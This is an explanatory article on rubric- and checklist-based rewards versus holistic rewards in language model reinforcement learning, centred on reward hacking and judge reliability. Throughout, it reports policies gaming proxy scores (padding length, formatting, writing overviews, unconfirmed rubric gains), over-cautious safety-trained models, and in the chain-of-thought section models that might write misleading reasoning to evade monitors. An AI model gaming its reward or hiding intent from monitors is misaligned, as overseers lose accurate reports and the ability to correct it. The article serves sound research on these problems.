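# Criterion-Specific Feedback and Reward Hacking in Language Model Training

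## Rewards, judges and how models learn to game them

Criterion-specific feedback scores a language model's responses during training against separately stated requirements. For a question about chest pain, one requirement might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and another that it asks how long the pain has lasted. The more familiar practice is to give the whole response one score for overall quality. Training against either kind of score leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce responses that score higher without being better. Written criteria became popular partly because people hoped they would make reward hacking harder.

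### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model (called the policy) receives a prompt and writes a response. A scoring procedure gives the response a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the algorithm uses only this number, anything the scoring procedure overlooks has no influence on the weights, and the policy tends to do more of whatever the procedure scores too highly.

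Most set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every text and grows as their probabilities become more different. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used such a penalty to keep their policy from producing only a single high-reward response.

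For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can supply the reward. Nobody can write such a program for a cover letter or for medical advice, so developers fall back on human judgement, which is slow and expensive. A reward model stretches a limited supply of it. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one; a second language model, fitted with an output that produces a single number, then learns to predict their choices. The standard training loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

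$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the response people preferred, $y^{-}$ the one they rejected, $R$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-style reward models, points out that the theoretical guarantees behind this method assume unlimited and consistent preference data, which no one has.

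A prompted judge is an existing language model that a developer instructs, without further training, to return a verdict, such as a mark out of ten for the whole response or a yes or no to one narrow question. Narrow questions are easier. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI observed in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that models are more accurate at deciding whether a text contains an apology than at rating a response against a long policy document. The judge's size also matters a lot. Average accuracy on their narrow questions, checked against the researchers' own labels, was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest. A holistic reward is a single score for overall quality that a reward model or a judge returns with no stated criteria.

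Algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into weight changes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024 and drives much of the work on written criteria, compares responses with one another. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

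A response whose reward is above the group's average has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one below the average becomes less likely. For example, if four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Now suppose that the four responses are equally good, but the judge gives three of them 0.6 and the fourth 0.7 because it is a little longer. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, larger than the best response earned in the first group, where the differences were real. The advantage would be the same if the judge had given it 0.61, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of the method, which gives extra influence to prompts on which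 the responses hardly differ. A small, consistent error in the judge can therefore strongly influence training once the policy's responses have become similar. The original GRPO objective can also favour longer responses regardless of the judge, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on GRPO-style objectives, reports that this finding led to a corrected variant called Dr. GRPO.

### The over-optimisation curve

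Training maximises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for a quality nobody can feed to the algorithm directly. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) defines it in much the same way. The term doesn't imply intent, so it also covers a policy that has simply drifted towards whatever the scorer rates too highly.

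Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take far more human labels than anyone wants to pay for, so they used a synthetic setup. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, replaced the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model, without using those scores in the policy's training.

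At first both scores rose together. Then the gold score flattened, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

under reinforcement learning, and $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$ under best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves early on and $\beta$ how quickly the damage accumulates. A little calculus shows where the damage takes over. In best-of-$n$ sampling the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is back to the quality it started with, now with a much higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested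 it at $n = 60{,}000$, where it held, which makes it more than a curve drawn through old points.

Larger proxies and more preference data both reduced the decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy of any size was hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

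The gold model only stands in for human raters, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what raters label as good and what they want. Other studies have found the same pattern, though. Rafailov and colleagues found it in direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and fitted a new scaling law that accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation.

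If the proxy were the gold score plus random noise, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall to the policy moving outside the distribution on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy scores length highly and the policy writes longer and longer answers. At some point extra length stops helping, but the proxy still rewards it. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been preferable. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models rely more on length. Correcting for length in the objective did not cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length seems to be one of several ways the over-optimisation shows up rather than its underlying cause.

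A reward model can learn to reward headings and bullet points in the same way, if the answers that raters preferred also tended to have them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) traced an assistant's habit of dodging any controversial question to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help someone in another country. Nobody had asked for evasion or US phone numbers, but a single preference label doesn't record why one response was preferred, so the reward model learns whatever reasons fit the labels.

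### From rules to rubrics

The obvious remedy is to ask raters for their reasons one at a time. Glaese and colleagues tried this at DeepMind with Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers questions and looks up evidence. They wrote 23 rules, such as bans on threatening statements and financial advice, and asked each participant to try to get the model to break one rule, then report whether it had. They used these reports to train one classifier that takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability of a violation. The reward in training combined a general preference score with the average of the rule scores. In an ablation, training on preferences alone made people like the responses much more but also made the agent break more rules. Following the rules had been an unstated part of "better", and raters had not been enforcing it. Adding the rule scores reduced violations.

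Constitutional AI appeared a few months later and made the goals of training readable. Training for harmlessness with human feedback had required tens of thousands of labels, usually private, and Bai and colleagues observed that no one could summarise the combined effect of that many labels even if a company published them. They replaced the labels with about ten written principles. The model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using a principle. Then, for the reinforcement learning stage, a model chose which of two responses better fitted a principle, and a preference model was trained on those choices. Anyone could read the principles, but the reward was still a single opaque number that depended on them only indirectly.

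*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single overall reward with separate rewards for different kinds of error. Annotators marked the stretch of text that contained an error and labelled its type. These labels were used to train three reward models: one for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence; one for false or unverifiable facts; and one for missing information. The first two gave rewards for individual clauses or sentences, so the training signal reflected the location of an error as well as its type. On long-form question answering, this method did better than ordinary preference training in all three error categories, and annotation took about six minutes per question for both. In a second experiment, rewarding each sentence gave a toxicity score of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for one reward on the whole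 text. Toxicity was the only criterion scored, so that gain came from the location of the rewards rather than from separate criteria.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards used a grader's verdicts directly in training. Mu and colleagues reduced a safety policy to yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the response contains a short apology or uses judgmental language. A prompted grader estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and a linear formula turned those probabilities into a reward, which they added to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness. This avoided first training a second model on the rules, a step where Bai's method and Sparrow's could both lose detail. Humans labelled 518 responses for the grader's prompts. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety feedback. But a model trained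 only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so much of the margin over human feedback is due to the human-feedback model having become over-cautious.

These rules were all general. A ban on judgmental language applies to any refusal, but it doesn't specify what a good answer to a question about drug interactions should contain. In 2025 researchers began to write criteria for each prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace these prompt-specific methods back to Constitutional AI. The methods include *Rubrics as Rewards* by Gunjal and colleagues and the checklist method of Viswanathan and colleagues. A rubric is the list of criteria for a prompt, usually with weights. In the simplest case, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge marks as met. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* traces the word "rubric" to educational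 assessment, where graders marked qualities separately to guard against the halo effect, the tendency of a good overall impression to raise every mark.

### HealthBench and RubricHub

Many experiments in this field rely on two collections of rubrics. One is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, which 262 physicians across 60 countries helped make, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each example pairs a conversation with criteria that physicians wrote for it. National Law Review's *HealthBench* counts 48,562 distinct criteria across seven themes, which include emergency referrals and whether the model seeks missing context. The 1,000 examples that are most difficult for models form a subset called HealthBench Hard.

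Physicians do not have time to write criteria for a hundred thousand training prompts. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead, for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and general chat. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each draft a rubric while looking at a sample response, because criteria written from the question alone tend to be generic. A further step merges the drafts and removes duplicates and conflicts. A model then compares two high-scoring responses, looks for what makes them exceptional, and adds criteria for it. For example, a check for correct code might become a check that the code handles edge cases efficiently. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria on average. The final rubrics are hard to satisfy, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, averages only about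 0.6 out of 1.

Li and colleagues used the rubrics to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first by fine-tuning it on high-scoring responses and then by reinforcement learning. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, just above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. But HealthBench also uses rubrics to score responses, so the result shows that skill at meeting one set of medical criteria carries over to another. It is weaker evidence about qualities that neither set covers.

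### What researchers hoped for

One hope for explicit criteria is that people can inspect the score. When a response gets 0.4, a developer can see which requirements it missed, check whether the judge was right, and rewrite any badly worded criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say the attraction of rubrics over holistic ratings is that they are easier to interpret and control. The format provides this benefit almost automatically, as long as someone reads the results for each criterion.

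The other hope is that such a score is harder to game, though this is an empirical claim and there are reasons to doubt it. A confident tone or an extra page earns nothing on a criterion such as whether the answer names the right drug, and a policy scored on thirty separate criteria seems to have fewer shortcuts than one scored on a single overall impression. But thirty criteria for content also encourage longer answers. A judge still has to decide whether each criterion is met, so the policy learns to write answers that this judge will pass. Mahmoud and colleagues call rubric rewards proxies like any other, and in their training runs some policies gained rubric score that stronger judges did not confirm.

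## How written criteria become a reward

Training on a rubric involves six steps: obtaining criteria, weighting them, sampling responses, collecting verdicts, computing rewards and updating the policy. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built this pipeline for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the policy.

### Obtaining the criteria

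Like Li and colleagues, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria, using GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. They gave the model each question with a reference answer and told it to write 7 to 20 items, each of which a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The rubrics they released average 7.5 items.

One example is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has essential items for applying the formula and for recommending about 150 mEq, and a less important item for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Because the expert knowledge is already in the criterion, a judge needs no medical training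 to look for "about 150 mEq" in a response, and a small, cheap model can do the checking. But the criterion also includes any narrowness in the reference answer, so a response that makes a good case for a different dose will fail that criterion.

Reference answers seem to help a model write better rubrics. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts that Gunjal and colleagues held out, the trained policy scored 35.9% when o3-mini had reference answers while writing the rubrics and 32.4% when it did not. Training on the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, so the rubrics o3-mini wrote with reference answers worked about as well as the physicians'.

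Many prompts have no reference answer. For these, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a search agent to collect facts, structural requirements and common mistakes over several rounds of queries, each building on earlier results. A model then condenses this evidence into criteria. For a question about attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another, one criterion requires at least two efficient methods and another forbids a specific false claim about how much computation is needed.

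Rubrics vary a lot with the model that writes them. GPT-5 wrote about 24 criteria per prompt in Mei and colleagues' pipeline, averaging five words each. Rubrics from existing benchmarks had about nine criteria, averaging 27 words each. The best rubric size depended on the task. When Mei and colleagues varied the size, the largest rubrics gave the best average score on search tasks (50.6, compared with 48.7 for the smallest), but the smallest did best on exam-style questions (72.8, compared with 69.0 for the largest).

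### Setting the weights

Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into four categories and give each a fixed, hand-chosen weight: Essential 1.0, Important 0.7, Optional 0.3 and Pitfall 0.9. A pitfall is a mistake that people or models often make on a given question.

The instructions to the rubric-writing model define an essential item as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but under the weights used, missing one lowers the score only modestly. Based on the category counts for the medical set, an average rubric has about 2.4 essential items, 2.6 important ones, 1.7 optional ones and one pitfall, for a total weight of about 5.6. A response that misses one essential item and meets everything else therefore still gets about 0.82 out of 1. The exact weights may not matter much, since removing the category labels in an ablation gave a slightly higher HealthBench score (38.8%, compared with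 37.2%).

It is easy to give a pitfall criterion the wrong sign. Gunjal and colleagues explain that they word pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. But they instruct the rubric-writing model to describe the mistake and give it a weight of −1 or −2. Their published examples mix the two styles. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault (not mentioning the risks of rapid overcorrection), while the one in a chemistry rubric describes correct behaviour (not treating boric acid as an ionic compound), yet both have a weight of −1. Taken literally, that weight penalises a correct answer on the chemistry item, and making it positive would reward a bad answer on the bicarbonate item.

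Removing the pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models struggle to predict which mistakes other models will make. Inconsistent wording could be another reason, if it reached the judge.

### Two ways to score

The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judges them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of getting from the rubric to a reward. In weighted-sum scoring, which they call explicit aggregation, the judge considers each criterion separately and the reward is

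$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not.

The usual reward for a mathematics problem is a special case of this formula. With a single criterion of weight 1, and a program that compares the response with the known answer $y$, it reduces to

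$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \mathrm{match}(y, \hat{y})$$

which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues therefore present rubric rewards as a generalisation of training on checkable answers. That is true of the algebra, but the reliability of an exact match doesn't carry over, because in a rubric each $c_j$ is usually a language model's opinion.

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is, but it does not change the update in standard GRPO. All responses to a prompt share the same total, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the update either, because GRPO subtracts the mean. So giving 0.9 to every response that avoids a mistake has exactly the same effect on training as taking 0.9 from every response that makes it.

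In whole-rubric scoring, or implicit aggregation, the judge reads the full list of criteria with their category labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(x, \hat{y}) = f_{\phi}\big(x, \hat{y}, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the text of criterion $j$ with its label, and $f_\phi$ is the judge. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, because the judge determines how much each failure lowers the rating. Its instructions are only to consider the rubric as a whole and to give lower ratings to responses that violate several items. This approach did somewhat better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't record which criteria a response failed. Also, with 16 responses to each prompt and only ten possible ratings, some responses must tie.

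### An example with a tie

In an invented example, a parent writes that their baby has a fever and asks what to do. The rubric has four criteria, with weights from Gunjal and colleagues: the response says when the baby needs urgent care (1.0), asks how old the baby is (0.7), mentions fluids (0.3) and avoids recommending aspirin (0.9). The policy writes four responses.

| Response | Urgent care (1.0) | Asks age (0.7) | Fluids (0.3) | No aspirin (0.9) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
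|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | – | – | met | 0.655 | 0 |
| B | – | met | met | met | 0.655 | 0 |
| C | met | met | met | met | 1.000 | +1.41 |
| D | – | – | – | met | 0.310 | −1.41 |

The weights add up to 2.9. Responses A and B each score 1.9 of that, C scores all of it and D scores 0.9. The mean reward is 0.655 and the standard deviation is about 0.244, which give the advantages in the last column. Training makes C more likely and D less likely, as it should.

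But A and B tie, although B never tells the parent when to seek urgent care. B makes up for this omission by asking about age and mentioning fluids, which together carry as much weight as the essential advice. Equal weights, which Mei and colleagues use, would make this worse. A would then score 0.5 and B 0.75, giving advantages of −0.45 and +0.45, so training would make the policy less likely to produce A and more likely to produce B. Under whole-rubric scoring, a sensible judge might rate A above B, but the instructions don't guarantee it. Other ways of combining the verdicts can break the tie.

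Penalties also need care. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, allows negative weights. It adds up the credits, subtracts the penalties and divides by the sum of the positive weights. If recommending aspirin carries a penalty of 0.9, the four responses score 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, and their advantages don't change.

However, the toolkit also raises any negative score to zero. Suppose a fifth response mentions fluids and recommends aspirin. Its total of −0.6 becomes 0, the same score as D, which gives neither useful nor dangerous advice. Gunjal and colleagues' formula would correctly rank D higher, giving it 0.310 and the fifth response 0.103.

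### Checklists from instructions

No one has written an ideal answer to most of the requests an assistant receives. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, developed a method for such requests called Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback. They started with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. For each instruction, a model writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?"

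Asking a model to extract a checklist from the instruction is the simplest method, but it tends to restate the instruction in pieces, so Viswanathan and colleagues started from failures instead. Four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each answer the instruction, producing responses of varying quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads them, lists the ways a response could fail, and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100.

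When the researchers compared checklists for 50 instructions by hand, they preferred this method 56% of the time and direct extraction 38% of the time. The biggest difference was in whether each item tested only one thing (90% compared with 68%). GPT-4o's judgments on 500 instructions also favored the method overall. However, GPT-4o rated the method's checklists as less comprehensive than the directly extracted ones, while the researchers had rated them as more comprehensive.

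Scoring combines a judge with small programs. The judge, the same 72-billion-parameter model, gives each response a score from 0 to 100 on each item, and Viswanathan and colleagues average 25 samples of that score to reduce noise. Language models are bad at counting letters and similar tasks, so a model also writes a short Python function for any item that code can check exactly. For example, a function can detect Arabic text by looking for characters in the Arabic Unicode ranges. The judge handles items such as whether a curriculum includes two mid-term exams, because an exam can be described in many ways.

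To discourage unreliable code, the prompt describes a cheap and trustworthy human expert who will handle everything else, and recommends deferring to that expert 95% of the time, though the judge actually does this work.

When an item has a program, the program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the item's final score is the average of that number and the judge's score. A correct program therefore only halves a judge's mistake. If a response lacks a required keyword and the judge gives it 100 anyway, the final score is 50.

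The judge can also correct the program's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. The program passed both a correct translation and a jumble of words and symbols from several languages. The checklist judge gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. Without a checklist, the same model gave both 100.

Viswanathan and colleagues define a response as acceptable only if the answer to every question on its checklist is yes. But their overall score is a weighted average, so it allows the same trade-offs as the fever rubric.

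Viswanathan and colleagues then use the scores to build training data rather than as direct rewards. The starting policy writes two responses to each instruction. They keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item, and label the response with the higher overall score "chosen" and the other "rejected". They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a small difference counts the same as a large one. Keeping pairs with large differences removes many pairs whose order is probably noise.

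With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, all the judging takes place before training starts. In GRPO, the judge scores new responses from the current policy at every step. The policy trained with DPO therefore can't discover a new weakness in the judge and exploit it further in the next batch, but it can still learn the mistakes in the original labels. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that some policies wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response directly address the request and have a suitable tone.

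### What the judge sees

For whole-rubric scoring, Gunjal and colleagues show the judge the prompt, the response and the rubric. They leave out the reference answer because the rubric is supposed to contain everything important in that answer. Viswanathan and colleagues show their judge the instruction, the response, one checklist question and a scoring guide, and tell it to ignore anything the question doesn't cover.

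Rao and Callison-Burch also make a separate call for each criterion, to limit the halo effect. Their judge must briefly explain each verdict, and it can answer that it is unable to assess a criterion. Developers must choose how to score that answer. By default, the benchmark runs skipped the criterion, which removed its weight from the total. Suppose that response B in the fever example were so vague about urgent care that the judge couldn't assess that criterion. B would meet all the remaining criteria and score 1.0, so using this setting in training would reward vague responses.

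Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer could show this to the judge as well, but OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

People and monitoring software read the chain of thought to find out whether a model is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes the cheating easier to catch. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that if the reward depended on the reasoning, models might learn to write misleading reasoning.

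That post is about OpenAI's own lapses, in which graders saw chains of thought during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. Even so, the recommendation describes what OpenAI intends to do, and its past training runs did not always follow it.

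A rubric can score explanations even when the chain of thought is hidden, as long as they appear in the response that the user reads. For example, Gunjal and colleagues' instructions suggest a criterion for presenting the explanation before the final answer.

### What judging costs

Judging criteria separately takes one verdict per criterion for each response. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average 7.5 items, so judging 16 responses takes about 120 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 ratings under whole-rubric scoring. Li and colleagues built rubrics of more than 30 criteria for medicine and writing, which would require about 500 verdicts for the same 16 responses.

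For checklist feedback, scoring the response pairs took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training a model on the results took about three hours on the same kind of machine. Sampling 5 scores per item instead of 25 reduced the judging to 40 hours. The time fell by less than a factor of five, presumably because the judge has to process the instruction and response once regardless of how many scores it samples. Results on two instruction-following benchmarks hardly changed, but on a third, FollowBench, the improvement became less consistent, especially for constraints on the content of an answer.

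Judging can cost very little in small experiments that use a cheap commercial model. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 50 steps and paid about $12 for Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses each, and the rubrics averaged 7.4 criteria. That is about 95,000 verdicts, or roughly a hundredth of a cent each if every criterion had its own call.

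A cheaper judge may also give higher scores. In a separate test of three AI research assistants, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash ranked the assistants in the same order as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a fifth to a sixth of the cost. But it gave OpenAI's assistant an average score of 0.77, compared with Sonnet's 0.62. In GRPO, the higher scores would cancel out only if the judge raised every response's score by the same amount.

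### Use by AI developers

Much of the published work on rubric training comes from companies. Gunjal and colleagues wrote their paper at Scale AI, some of the work on checklist feedback took place at Apple, and Mei and colleagues include researchers from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The experiments in these papers used open Qwen models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are evidence that these companies are interested in the method, but not that they use it in their products.

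There is more direct evidence that OpenAI trains its recent models on scores from other language models. Redwood Research describes the company's graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which influence the reward. That description could apply equally to a grader with a detailed rubric for each prompt or to one that gives a single holistic score.

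## Criterion-specific and holistic rewards compared in training

To compare two kinds of reward fairly, researchers would train the same model twice with the same prompts and algorithm, changing only the reward. Gunjal and colleagues came close to this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a Qwen2.5 policy under five rewards, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge each time, and tested the resulting policies on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

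### Rubrics compared with a mark out of ten

Two of the five rewards were holistic. For the bare rating, the judge read the question and the response and gave an overall mark from 1 to 10. For the reference-based rating, it also read a reference answer and marked the response against it.

The other three rewards used criteria. Two used rubrics written for each prompt, one with whole-rubric scoring and one with weighted-sum scoring. The third applied the same four equally weighted criteria to every prompt: the response should be correct, complete, concise and useful.

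Whole-rubric scoring gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over the bare rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. A 7% relative gain could be a rise of only 2.5 percentage points, from 35% to 37.5%. The margin over the reference-based rating was small.

The four generic criteria did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people usually make on it. Splitting quality into named parts is therefore not enough. Deciding whether a response about kidney stones is "correct" poses much the same problem for a judge as giving it a mark out of ten.

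The judge's instructions for whole-rubric scoring and for the bare rating are almost identical. Both ask for a single number from 1 to 10, and the main difference is that the whole-rubric instructions list the criteria. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test of whether stating the criteria helps, but it doesn't test whether scoring each one separately does. Weighted-sum scoring, which collected a separate verdict on each criterion, did slightly worse.

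### What the reference answer contributes

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Four of their HealthBench scores separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by o3-mini | 32.0% | 35.9% |

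In the top row, the judge itself reads the reference answer. In the bottom row, only the model that writes the rubric does.

Compared with the bare rating, a reference answer adds 7.8 points and a rubric adds 8.1. Together they add 12.0, less than the sum of the two, probably because both give the judge some of the same information about what a good answer to the question contains. For a developer who already has reference answers, turning them into rubrics adds 4.2 points, a relative gain of 13%. The headline figure of 31% is larger because it compares rubrics with a judge that had no reference answers.

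How the reference answers are used also matters. Fine-tuning the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%, less than the bare rating.

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the weakest prompt-specific rubrics scored 32.0% and the reference-based rating scored 31.7%. They write that even these rubrics significantly outperformed the rating, but it would be safer to call the result a tie, because two runs that seem to have used the same recipe differed by more. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers scored 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in the ablation of rubric design.

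Having a model work out what an answer should contain before anyone judges a response seems to help, even if that model is small. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 31.9%, about 8 points more than with the bare rating. In the same comparison, the policy scored 32.4% with o3-mini's rubrics and 34.2% with GPT-4o's. This suggests that the gain from o3-mini's rubrics does not come mainly from knowledge that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, lacks.

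### One judge for training and testing

GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward and also graded HealthBench. This was true for the policy trained on the bare rating as well as the rubric-trained policies, so all of them could learn which responses GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But the objection applies more to the rubric-trained policies, because HealthBench grades responses against particular written criteria, and only those policies were rewarded when GPT-4o-mini judged that they met such criteria. If the judge tends to accept a vague mention of a warning sign as a full explanation, rubric training would teach the policy to write vague mentions, and HealthBench would count them as successes.

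HealthBench also rewards covering a list of specific points, which training on rubrics encourages. This gives the rubric-trained policy a less suspicious advantage, which Li and colleagues' model also had.

Neither problem affects GPQA-Diamond. Each question has a correct option, and a program extracts the policy's choice, with GPT-4o used only when the program can't find one. The 7% gain therefore can't come from learning to write what the judge scores highly. However, Gunjal and colleagues tested each trained policy ten times with the answer options reshuffled, so their error bars measure variation between those tests but not between repeated training runs.

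In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) also found gains on multiple-choice science questions. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions and rubrics that a model had generated from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge had access to the source passage, but the policy did not. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 25.2% to 33.9% on the larger GPQA Main set. Mathematics scores rose less, from 50.1% to 52.9% on MATH and from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K.

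Bhattarai and colleagues compared the trained policy only with its starting point, so a holistic reward on the same questions might have done as well. The starting scores on GPQA are also about what random guessing among four options would give, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to give a definite answer in the expected format.

The advantage of rubrics also seems to vary with the judge. In an appendix, Gunjal and colleagues repeated their medical training with four judges:

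| Judge | Whole-rubric scoring | Bare rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

They conclude that rubrics help smaller judges most. The 7B result fits this, but with the 14B judge the two rewards were nearly equal. With a rubric, the smallest Qwen judge trained a better policy than the two larger ones, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

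### Checklists compared with reward models

Gunjal's holistic rewards all came from a prompted judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared checklists with the more common holistic reward, a model trained on human preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated their DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the scorer used to choose the better response in each pair.

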